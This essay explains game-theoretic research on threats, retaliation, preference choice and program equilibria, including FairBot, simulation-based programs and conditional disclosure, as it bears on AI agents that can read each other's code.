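The agent also has to choose a starting point. Suppose A starts out certain that *u* is one fifth when it is really three fifths. Retaliating gives A an average of 6.4, less than the 7 it would get by never retaliating, and because A is certain, no amount of experience will change its mind. A less confident starting belief would help, because the best policy might be to stop retaliating after a run of failures. But A can allow only for possibilities that its starting beliefs include. Choosing a later starting point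 would let A learn more first, but if B has already read A's code and decided by then, a new policy can't influence B. The pressure to settle policies early is one cause of commitment races.

Parfit's objection applies here too, because an updateless islander would die for the coconut if ignoring every threat had looked best at the start. Whether this counts as rational matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, since the designer can choose how the agent reasons and compare the average results by the original goals, where 8.8 is better than 7.

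### Refusing threats and punishing those who make them

Parfit's islander refuses to give in to threats but does not want revenge, so his policy differs from punishing whoever makes a threat. The payoffs below are for a case in which B demands 3 from A and threatens to damage A's property, which would also leave B somewhat worse off.

| What happens | (A, B) |
|---|---|
| B makes no threat | (10, 5) |
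| B threatens and A pays | (7, 8) |
| B threatens, A refuses and B backs down | (10, 5) |
| B threatens, A refuses and B carries it out | (4, 3) |

If B has committed itself to carrying out the threat, an ordinary A pays, because 7 is better than 4. But if B can see beforehand that A never pays, B has no reason to make the threat, since threatening would get it at most 5 and perhaps only 3. A has then protected itself without being ready to hurt anyone. Gauthier suggests that resisting threats may be the rational reply to someone who makes them, and that threats might disappear among fully rational people.

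Refusing still requires a commitment, because A loses 3 by refusing once a committed B has made the threat. If a share *u* of extortionists threaten refusers anyway and carry out their threats, a refuser averages 10 − 6*u*, the same as a retaliator gets in the deterrence example. An updateless agent could refuse for the same reason that it could retaliate.

Refusal doesn't help A in the original deterrence example, because B can take what it wants without A's agreement. Only defence or the prospect of retaliation can stop B there. Refusal also fails if B benefits from doing the damage. Suppose carrying out the threat leaves B with 6 instead of 3. B would then rather do the damage than leave A alone, whatever A's policy on threats. Parfit calls this a warning rather than a threat, which would be worse for both sides if carried out. The prospect of retaliation might still deter B, since losing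 7 would bring B down to −1.

A third difficulty arises when B can't tell who will refuse. Suppose B threatens everyone, always carries out its threats, and meets refusers a fraction *r* of the time. It averages 8 − 5*r*, which is more than the 5 it gets without threats as long as fewer than 60 percent of its targets refuse. If refusers also retaliate, at a further loss of 3 to themselves and 7 to B, then B averages 8 − 12*r* and stops gaining from threats once a quarter of targets resist. Revenge therefore adds deterrence when targets are hard to tell apart, though most of the benefit goes to other targets, while each avenger ends up with 1 instead of 4. If A is transparent and B already recognises it as a refuser, revenge gives A no further protection against this kind of threat and increases the losses when deterrence fails.

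### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

To refuse threats, A must be able to recognise them. Miller and colleagues, who suggest that an AI might give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, admit that blackmail is hard to define. In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has changed its goals so that it cannot bear to receive less than $80. This looks close to blackmail, but the other agent might reasonably hold out for $50, and a barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95 also withholds something until she is paid. They add that an AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, and too broad a ban on paying would prevent this.

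One possible test is whether refusing leaves A worse off than if the other party had never appeared. The customer who refuses to pay gets no latte but keeps the $3.95, so the barista is making an offer. Unfortunately, the demand for $80 also counts as an offer under this test, because A would have had none of the $100 without the other agent.

Gauthier's definition suggests a different test, whether carrying out the threat would leave the person who makes it worse off. He says that a farmer who won't help a neighbour unless the neighbour helps him is not making a threat. By this test, the barista isn't making one either, assuming that she would lose money by giving the coffee away. The agent demanding $80 is making a threat, because it would walk away from $20 and get nothing. But an agent that insists on $50 would also walk away from $20, so this test counts a demand for an equal split as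 a threat.

A needs some standard of what each side is due to object to $80 but not to $50, and B may have a different standard. If A thinks each should get half, and B sincerely believes its extra work entitles it to $60, each may regard the other as an extortionist. If both refuse to give way, neither gets anything.

A could reduce this danger by refusing only some of the time. If A accepts a demand for $80 with a probability of 60 percent, B can expect $48 on average, slightly less than the $50 it would get from an equal split. If B demands $60, A could accept 80 percent of the time, and B's expected payoff would still be $48. B then gains nothing by asking for more than half, but an honest disagreement of this size would still usually end in a deal.

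## What happens when agents choose their preferences and others can see them

So far, A has usually chosen its disposition and B has only reacted. But if A can edit its goals, B can probably edit its own too. B might respond to a vindictive A by becoming an agent that attacks no matter what, and A would then have done better to stay as it was. Economists study where such choices lead by treating the choice of preferences as a game in itself.

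### Choosing preferences before playing

Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado (2017), in *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, model the choice of preferences in two steps. Each player first picks a utility function, which can rank the outcomes in any way. The players then see one another's choices and play the game with their new preferences. But they judge the result by their material payoffs, which correspond to an agent's original goals.

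Write *U* for a player's material payoffs and *u* for the preferences it picks. An outcome *s* is a mental equilibrium if the players can pick preferences such that:

- *s* is a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs *u*, so no player can get something it now likes better by acting differently on its own; and
- no player can gain materially by picking other preferences. If one player switches to a different *u* while the others keep theirs, the new game has no Nash equilibrium that gives this player a higher *U* than *s* does.

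This definition makes players optimistic, because a switch counts as a gain if even one equilibrium of the new game is better for the player who switches. Winter and colleagues prove that two-player games have the same set of possible outcomes if players instead switch only when every new equilibrium is better for them.

They had human emotions in mind. Evolution may have selected these emotions, or they may respond to incentives. In their example, a passenger's flight has been cancelled. If he sees the others leave quietly, he will probably leave too. If he hears that an acquaintance got onto another flight by being assertive, he is likely to become genuinely angry. An AI that can rewrite its goals fits the model more literally than the passenger does.

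### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. In the division example, each player's security level is 2, because a player who yields gets at least 2 and one who insists may get −5. In the deterrence example, A can guarantee itself 7 by never retaliating, and B can guarantee itself 5 by never attacking.

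Winter and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, an outcome is a mental equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least its security level. A player can't get less, because it could guarantee itself that level by switching to preferences under which it always takes its safest action.

To prove the converse, take any outcome that gives both players at least their security levels. Suppose each player cares only about following this rule: do its part in the outcome if the other does, and otherwise respond with an action that leaves the other no better off than in that outcome. Such a response always exists. If B had an action that earned it more than the outcome whatever A did, B's security level would be higher than its payoff in the outcome, which contradicts the assumption. Each player follows its rule regardless of its material payoff, so neither can gain by choosing different preferences.

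In the deterrence example, peace at (10, 5) and an unanswered attack at (7, 8) can both be mental equilibria, but retaliation at (4, 1) cannot. Peace holds if A is vindictive, with *v* above 3, and B has ordinary preferences, because B would get only 1 by becoming a relentless attacker. The unanswered attack holds if B is a relentless attacker and A has ordinary preferences, because A would get only 4 by becoming vindictive. So being able to become vindictive does not guarantee A peace when B can also choose its preferences.

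In the ultimatum game, any split of the pot can be an equilibrium. For example, if the responder would rather get nothing than less than 90 percent, and the proposer would rather get nothing than less than 10 percent, the responder gets 90 percent. Winter and colleagues find that the outcome depends only on which offers each player considers unacceptable, not on how they rank the acceptable ones. So a vindictive agent's share depends on what it regards as a wrong, and the theory places almost no limit on that.

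Visible preferences make no difference in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A could get more than its security level only if B got less than its own, and B can always prevent that.

### Restraint and revenge in the division example

Two ordinary players cannot settle on both yielding in the division example, because each would rather insist against an opponent who yields.

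Winter and colleagues work out which preferences would let them settle on it. Leaving aside players who are indifferent between outcomes, each player must have both of these preferences:

- If the other yields, it would rather yield and get 5 than insist and get 8.
- If the other insists, it would rather insist and get −5 than yield and get 2.

The first preference is restraint and the second is vindictiveness. If A has restraint but is not vindictive, it yields no matter what B does, so B can get 8 instead of 5 by choosing to be an agent that always insists. If A is vindictive but has no restraint, it insists no matter what B does. This makes A the extortionist described earlier, and B does best to yield and accept 2. A's vindictiveness helps keep both agents yielding only if A also refuses to exploit a B that yields.

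In the deterrence example, A needed no restraint because it had no opportunity to exploit B. Most dealings between agents are probably more like the division example, where either side can wrong the other. An agent designed to punish wrongs but not to avoid committing them might protect itself well against attackers and still be unable to share anything peacefully.

Even with both preferences, peace is not certain. Suppose A loses 4 in satisfaction when it exploits B and gains 8 when it harms a B that insisted. Its preferences are then as follows:

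| How A values the outcome | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 5 | 2 |
| **A insists** | 4 | 3 |

If B has the same preferences, both yielding is an equilibrium, but so is both insisting. A yields if it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to insist, and insists if it thinks B is more likely than that to do so. An ordinary A does the reverse, and yields once that chance passes 30 percent. So if two agents with these preferences expect a fight, they will have one, and each will get −5 by its original goals. The definition of mental equilibrium requires only that peace be one of the equilibria of the chosen preferences, not that the agents reach it.

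The exploitative outcome, (8, 2), is also a mental equilibrium. It occurs when A always insists and B keeps its ordinary preferences. B cannot make A stop insisting by changing its own preferences, and A already has the highest payoff in the game. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives (2, 8). The model does not determine which agent becomes the extortionist, though in practice that may depend on who commits first.

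Letting the two agents choose their preferences jointly would not solve this. Winter and colleagues also consider equilibria in which no group of players can all gain by changing their preferences together. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation meets this condition. But in the division example (5, 5), (8, 2) and (2, 8) all meet it, because every move from one to another makes somebody worse off, so an extortionist would have no reason to agree to change.

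### Fixed spite, fixed kindness and reciprocity

Restraint and vindictiveness look like opposites, since a restrained agent passes up a gain at B's expense and a vindictive one takes a loss to harm B. An agent with a constant attitude to B cannot have both. Suppose A values its own payoff plus *w* times B's, where a positive *w* is altruism and a negative *w* is spite. A shows restraint in the division example only if 5 + 5*w* > 8 + 2*w*, which requires *w* > 1. A prefers fighting to being exploited only if −5 − 5*w* > 2 + 8*w*, which requires *w* to be below about −0.54.

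Winter and colleagues get a similar result for a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A spiteful player cheats whatever the other player does. An altruist, who adds *w* times the other player's payoff to their own, won't cheat a cooperator if 4 + 4*w* is at least 5, so *w* must be at least one quarter. But the altruist will also cooperate with a cheat if 5*w* is at least 1 + *w*, which gives the same threshold. Any altruist who won't cheat a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a cheat, so the other player gains by going back to purely selfish preferences.

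An aversion to inequality does better in some games. In the division example, an agent that dislikes inequality strongly enough will share equally and will also prefer (−5, −5) to (2, 8). But this works only because exploiting the other player in that example leads to an unequal result. Winter and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays (40, 60), and the first player can get (45, 45) by cheating. If the first player dislikes inequality, cheating offers both a higher payoff and an equal result.

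Reciprocal preferences work in every prisoner's dilemma. In one version in the paper, both players lose a lot of satisfaction whenever one cooperates and the other cheats. Each player therefore wants to match what the other does, so it won't cheat a cooperator or cooperate with a cheat.

Still, fixed attitudes can survive when others can see them, even if they don't support cooperation. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game with a continuous range of actions, and for almost any way of distorting a player's preferences, some degree of the distortion benefits the player. A small distortion affects the player's payoff in two ways. It slightly changes the player's own action, which barely affects the payoff because small departures from the best action make very little difference. It also changes the other player's response, which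 usually affects the payoff more. This second effect may help or hurt, but if a little spite hurts, a little altruism will generally help. The same result applies to hiring a delegate with different preferences.

The proof does not cover games with only a few possible actions. In the deterrence example, A's desire for revenge has no effect until *v* passes 3. A designer therefore cannot assume that a mild desire for revenge would give an agent even slight protection in such a game.

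Whether spite or altruism survives depends on how the players affect each other. In a second paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), a player whose action is *x* earns *x*(*a* − *by* − *x*), where *y* is the other player's action and *a* is a positive constant. Each player's activity harms the other if *b* is positive, as when two firms sell competing products, and helps the other if *b* is negative. As the more successful types spread, the weight that each player puts on the other's payoff, regardless of what the other has done, settles at −*b*/(2 + *b*). With *b* = 0.3 this is −0.13, a mild spite that leaves both players with about half a percent less than if neither were spiteful. With *b* = −0.3 it is 0.18, a mild altruism.

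In *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, Sethi and Somanathan study agents that want to harm players who care only about their own material payoff and help players who are altruistic enough. These agents can invade a population of self-interested players. They lower overall efficiency while rare, because they mostly meet players they want to harm, but raise it once they are common.

This is close to a vindictive disposition, but the agent is responding to another agent's character rather than to a wrong that agent has committed. A transparent agent could easily move from this disposition to a vindictive one, because it might see in another agent's code that the agent would exploit it given the chance, and treat that as a wrong already done.

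### When nobody can see the preferences

All of this depends on players seeing one another's chosen preferences. Winter and colleagues note that when players cannot, the only mental equilibria left are the Nash equilibria of the original game. A can then no longer use its preferences to convince B that it is committed to anything. In the division example, mutual yielding is no longer an equilibrium, but exploitation still is, since (8, 2) and (2, 8) are Nash equilibria.

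Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reach a related conclusion in a model where evolution, rather than the agents, selects preferences. Agents meet in random pairs and act on their preferences, and agents with higher material payoffs become more common. When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the division example, this means an average of 5 each, which rules out fights. Roughly, if a population were doing worse, newcomers that recognised each other could cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as the existing agents do, and they would spread.

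This is more encouraging than the long list of mental equilibria. An agent that was always exploited would average 2 and soon be replaced by others. But this pressure depends on random meetings within one population, so the argument doesn't apply if A has to deal with the same extortionist every day.

Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In the division example, if the agents all belong to one population and cannot tell each other apart, the only such equilibrium is for each to insist 30 percent of the time. They then average 4.1 instead of 5, and 9 percent of meetings end in a fight.

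They also find that when preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by acting differently) is stable. In the deterrence example, the unanswered attack is a strict equilibrium, but peace is not, because as long as B stays away, A gets 10 whether or not it would have retaliated. If B can't see A's preferences, A could stop wanting revenge without any immediate loss, and peace would last only until attackers found out.

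Some dispositions may persist even if others can see them only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues study players who overestimate the return on their own actions. This overconfidence can benefit the players by changing how rivals respond. If rivals can see it in only half of all encounters, it settles at roughly half the level it would reach if they always saw it. It disappears only when rivals never see it or when the players have no effect on each other. Noisy signals about preferences can also be useful, but how well others can read an AI agent's disposition is a separate problem.

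### Where AI agents may not fit these models

In the model of mental equilibrium, a player can choose any preferences exactly and without effort. An agent with an explicit utility function might come close to this. A developer who trains a neural network to be vindictive towards exploiters would have much less control, and might get a network that is also vindictive towards competitors, or one that has lost its restraint. In the division example, an agent without restraint takes 8 from an ordinary opponent, so a developer who looks only at the agent's payoff might not notice the fault.

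The players also keep their preferences until the game ends. Winter and colleagues suggest studying players who can change theirs partway through, but the main results do not cover such changes, including the risk that A will delete its desire for revenge after an attack.

Not all of the two-player results hold for larger groups either. With four or more players, every outcome, even the worst, satisfies the original definition of mental equilibrium. This happens because the other players can have preferences such that, if one player changes its own, the new game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on a definite action. The definition then does not count the change as an improvement. Winter and colleagues fix this by also counting a change as an improvement if it gives the player a strategy that it always prefers and that guarantees it a higher material payoff. The security level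 is then again the only limit for four or more players, which still leaves a very wide range of outcomes for a world with many AI agents.

AI agents may also be able to choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that, in this case, neither resistance to exploitation nor the ability to cooperate efficiently is enough by itself for a type to prevail in every game. In the division example, if others could find a partner willing to share, they would avoid an extortionist that always insists. This would weaken it, but not the attacker in the deterrence example, who doesn't need a willing partner.

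Finally, players in these models can commit only through their preferences. An agent that can read another's code could instead follow an instruction that refers to that code, without changing its own preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* suggests that the advantage of altruistic or spiteful preferences may disappear when agents can use such strategies, unless complexity carries a large enough penalty.

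## Programs that read each other's code

An agent whose code others can read may not need a vindictive disposition to make its threats credible. Its code can contain an instruction that depends on the other agent's code, such as "cooperate if the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defect". Game theorists study such instructions in program games, where each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then chooses the player's action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

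Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives it these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **A defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Defecting always pays 1 more, so two ordinary players get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

### Cooperating only with a copy

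Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file to read. He proposed that both players submit this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. They cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect. The economist Preston McAfee published this idea in 1984, and J. V. Howard did in 1988.

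This program recognises only exact copies of itself. If one programmer leaves an extra space in the code, the two programs defect against each other. They also defect if one programmer words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones they already know about.

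### Lawyers and other conditional commitments

Commitments that depend on each other can also fail to produce any outcome. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might run.

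They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, and either spouse can also do without a lawyer. With the payoffs above, A gets:

| A's choice | B hires flexible | B hires tough | B cooperates, no lawyer | B is aggressive, no lawyer |
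|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Be aggressive, no lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whichever lawyer B hires, a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, and it is better than the others if B hires one too. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each spouse gets 2. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other side's flexible lawyer then becomes aggressive. Flexible lawyers are always aggressive towards tough ones, so that lawyer doesn't have to resent the switch.

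Kalai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two-player games with finitely many actions. A player's individually rational level is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. In any such game, one set of conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least this level, while leaving both players free not to commit. The result is called a "folk theorem" after similar results about repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds, but it applies to games played only once.

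Suppose each player's commitment contains a description of an agreed outcome and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, both players carry out the agreement; otherwise, each plays its fallback, which is chosen to hold the other to its individually rational payoff. A player therefore can't gain by submitting a different description.

Some agreements need a coin toss. In one of the paper's examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The fair solution is to toss a coin for who relinquishes, which gives each player an average of 5. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and their highest equal payoff is an average of 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues create a shared coin toss by having each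 player submit a number between 0 and 1, adding the two numbers and keeping only the part after the decimal point. If one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can control the outcome.

In two-player games, the individually rational level equals the security level if players can randomise. The limit is therefore the same one that Winter and colleagues found for players who choose their preferences, and just as many outcomes are possible. In the division example, two programs that yield to a copy and insist against anything else get 5 each, and neither player gains by switching, which would bring at most 2. Programs can also support an unequal division, (8, 2). If A and B submit programs for different agreements, both fallbacks run and the players end at (−5, −5). The same mistake in the prisoner's dilemma leaves them at (1, 1), which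 is no worse than having no programs. Kalai and colleagues expect the parties to talk beforehand and settle on one contract, as people usually do.

### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine which programs to cooperate with. Their FairBot reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

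Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is harder to see. Each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none solved it correctly at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone can verify this from the code, so the condition of the theorem holds and a proof of cooperation exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline how the argument avoids going round in circles:

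1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof and combine it with what S states, which gives them a proof that both cooperate.
3. Once they have a proof that both cooperate, they cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so S now has a proof.
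5. Because S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are written in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems. A real computer can't search through proofs of every length, so Critch studied programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. Two FairBots cooperate if this limit is high enough, but if it is too low they find no proof and defect. Differently written programs with different limits also cooperate if the limits are high enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

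The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. This program never exploits anyone, but when two of them meet with high enough limits on their proof searches, they both defect, by the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Two armed agents that kept the peace unless they could prove that the other would attack would therefore attack each other. A designer trying to build a forgiving agent could easily make cooperation the default and get this result.

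FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 where it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but it exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. A program that is visibly unable to punish is therefore at a disadvantage among PrudentBots.

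Exploiting harmless programs can be risky, though. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games, pointed out that a player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that treat the first one well. A program that meets the first can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation run by the second.

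### Programs that simulate each other

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. If both programs follow the obvious rule of simulating the other and copying what it does, neither ever acts, because each simulation starts another.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a small probability *ε* of cooperating without looking:

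> With probability *ε*, cooperate. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one and do what it does.

Suppose *ε* is 1 percent. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 runs on average, when one program cooperates without running another simulation. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 1 percent of the time, so it averages 1.02 instead of 2. With a smaller *ε*, defectors gain less, but the simulations take longer.

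Oesterheld's program behaves much like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, except that the earlier rounds are only simulated. It can also cooperate with programs of a different design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses quite different programs that other researchers have proposed for the same purpose, and in the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explained why his simulation-based program cooperates with those that look for proofs. A proof-based program can prove from the simulator's code that the simulator will match its cooperation, so it cooperates, and the simulator then does the same.

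### Three or more players

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. The number of simulations would grow too fast for the small chance of stopping to end them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen player isn't enough, because a program may then be unable to tell a wrongdoer from a player punishing a wrongdoer.

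In their example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to each of the three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, and it still has 8 after player 1 takes 3 away. Player 2 ends up with less than 6 only if player 3 also defects, which leaves player 2 with 5. Player 3 may therefore defect either to cheat or to help punish player 2. If player 1 has simulated only player 3, it can't determine whom to punish.

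Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *ε*, and treats this count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players in the earlier rounds by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the start. All the simulations then stop at the same point, and each program has the whole imaginary history, including who defected first.

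If the programs share a list of random numbers, they can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its individually rational level. If they draw their own random numbers, they simulate different histories, and one may punish a player while another cooperates with it. A player who cheats only occasionally can take advantage of this, because the others will rarely catch it at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can. Full cooperation is still possible in their three-player example, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions.

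### A program for the deterrence example

In all these designs, punishment is the code that runs when the test for cooperation fails. For example, Tennenholtz's general program, which works for any number of players, lists the actions that would hold each player down to its individually rational level. It uses an entry only if that player has submitted a different program, so the punishment requires no motive to harm anyone.

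In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing someone means defecting, which pays best anyway. Retaliation in the deterrence example is different because it leaves A with 4 instead of 7. But a program that doesn't weigh up payoffs after an attack will carry it out regardless. A could submit these two lines:

> If B does not attack, do nothing.
> If B attacks, retaliate.

B could submit a program that simulates A's response to an attack and attacks only if A would not retaliate. The result is peace at (10, 5). B would get only 1 by attacking, and A would get 7 with a program that did not retaliate. B needs just one simulation, which can't loop forever because A's program responds to the attack without reading B's code.

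As with preferences, the unanswered attack at (7, 8) is also an equilibrium, this time with B submitting a program that always attacks.

If A's program reads B's code as well, the two can agree on something in between. Suppose they use a public coin toss and A submits this program:

> If B's program is the agreed one and the coin shows heads, let B's attack pass.
> Otherwise, retaliate against any attack.

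B's agreed program attacks only when the coin lands heads if A has submitted the program above, and always attacks if A has submitted anything else. With these programs, A averages 8.5 and B averages 6.5. Neither switches to another program, because A could then get at most 7 and B at most 5. A never retaliates as long as both keep to the agreement.

All of this assumes that A has to run the program B has read, and can't delete the instruction to retaliate once an attack has happened.

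### Information that a player wants to keep private

So far, the players have known everything about the game except each other's programs. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which commitments help players who know different things. A treasure lies in one of three places, and two people have to meet there to dig it up. They live at two different places of the three, and each knows only whether the treasure is where they live. If they can't communicate, they dig it up at most two thirds of the time.

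Suppose each agent can commit to being "stubborn" or "flexible". A stubborn agent stays at home. A flexible agent goes to the other's home if the other is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each is stubborn only when the treasure is at its own home, they always meet where the treasure is.

But a player often prefers not to reveal what it knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers two countries that dispute a territory. To put numbers on the example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only country 2 knows which it is. Its expected payoff from a war is therefore 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

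Country 1 makes a single offer. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8, but a strong country 2 fights and country 1 gets 0.2 on average. If it offers 0.6, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 0.4. Country 1 does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds, and a strong country 2 then goes to war.

Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out because an inspection would get it an offer of no more than 0.6, which is what it expects from fighting.

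Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. Country 2's program reveals its strength and its weak point only if country 1's program will leave the weak point alone and keep to an agreed division. If country 2 is strong, the two countries might agree on 0.3 and 0.7, which is better for both than war. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support every efficient outcome in which each player, given what it knows, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. With more than two players, those who punish a deviator share their information with each other but keep it from the deviator, because the punishment may work only if the deviator stays uncertain.

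They also give a version that uses simulation, in the style of Oesterheld's program. It is only approximately an equilibrium, because the programs sometimes have to cooperate without first simulating each other. When *ε* is 1 percent, a deviator can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

An agent that shows its code may reveal its secrets along with its strategy. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, so that others can inspect the strategy alone. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises two doubts about conditional commitments. Revealing strategies or source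 code may be impractical, and separately built agents may have incompatible commitments.

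## Whether conditional code makes vindictiveness unnecessary

In the deterrence example, a two-line program that retaliates against any attack gives A the same peace at (10, 5) as a desire for revenge, and A's goals stay as they were. This suggests a general argument against vindictive dispositions:

1. A vindictive disposition benefits an agent only by making others expect it to retaliate.
2. Conditional code can make others expect the same thing.
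3. Conditional code can also limit retaliation, aim it and switch it off.
4. So an agent whose code others can read has no use for a vindictive disposition.

The argument is mostly right about simple cases like the deterrence example. It is weaker where A can't list in advance the wrongs it wants to deter, and where others can't read A's code.

### Whether the benefit comes only from credibility

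Harming others sometimes advances an agent's goals directly, whatever the others expect. Suppose A's original goal is to finish ahead of B rather than to get a high payoff. After an attack, A is 1 behind if it does nothing (7 against 8) and 3 ahead if it retaliates (4 against 1). A would then retaliate without any desire for revenge. This A doesn't need a vindictive disposition either, because its original goal already makes its threat to retaliate credible.

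The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other ways an AI could become spiteful. It might learn from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, or its training might generalise badly. Neither possibility shows that an AI would benefit from being vindictive, so they don't count against the argument. But vindictiveness could still be common among AI systems even if it were useless to them.

### Replacing a preference with a fixed action

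*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, examines whether spite and altruism survive once agents have another way to commit. This alternative is less flexible than conditional code because an agent commits to one fixed action, which the other player knows before choosing its own.

The paper uses the game in which Heifetz and colleagues found mild spite and mild altruism. A player who chooses *x* when the other chooses *y* earns *x*(*a* − *by* − *x*). With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, each player's activity harms the other, and two ordinary players each choose 4 and earn 16. If one becomes spiteful and puts a weight of −0.2 on the other's payoff, it chooses about 4.21, and the other cuts back to about 3.95. The spiteful player earns 16.07 and the ordinary one 15.58.

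The spiteful player gains here because the ordinary player gives way. If the ordinary player had committed to choosing 4, the spiteful player would earn only 15.96, less than the 16 it would get without spite.

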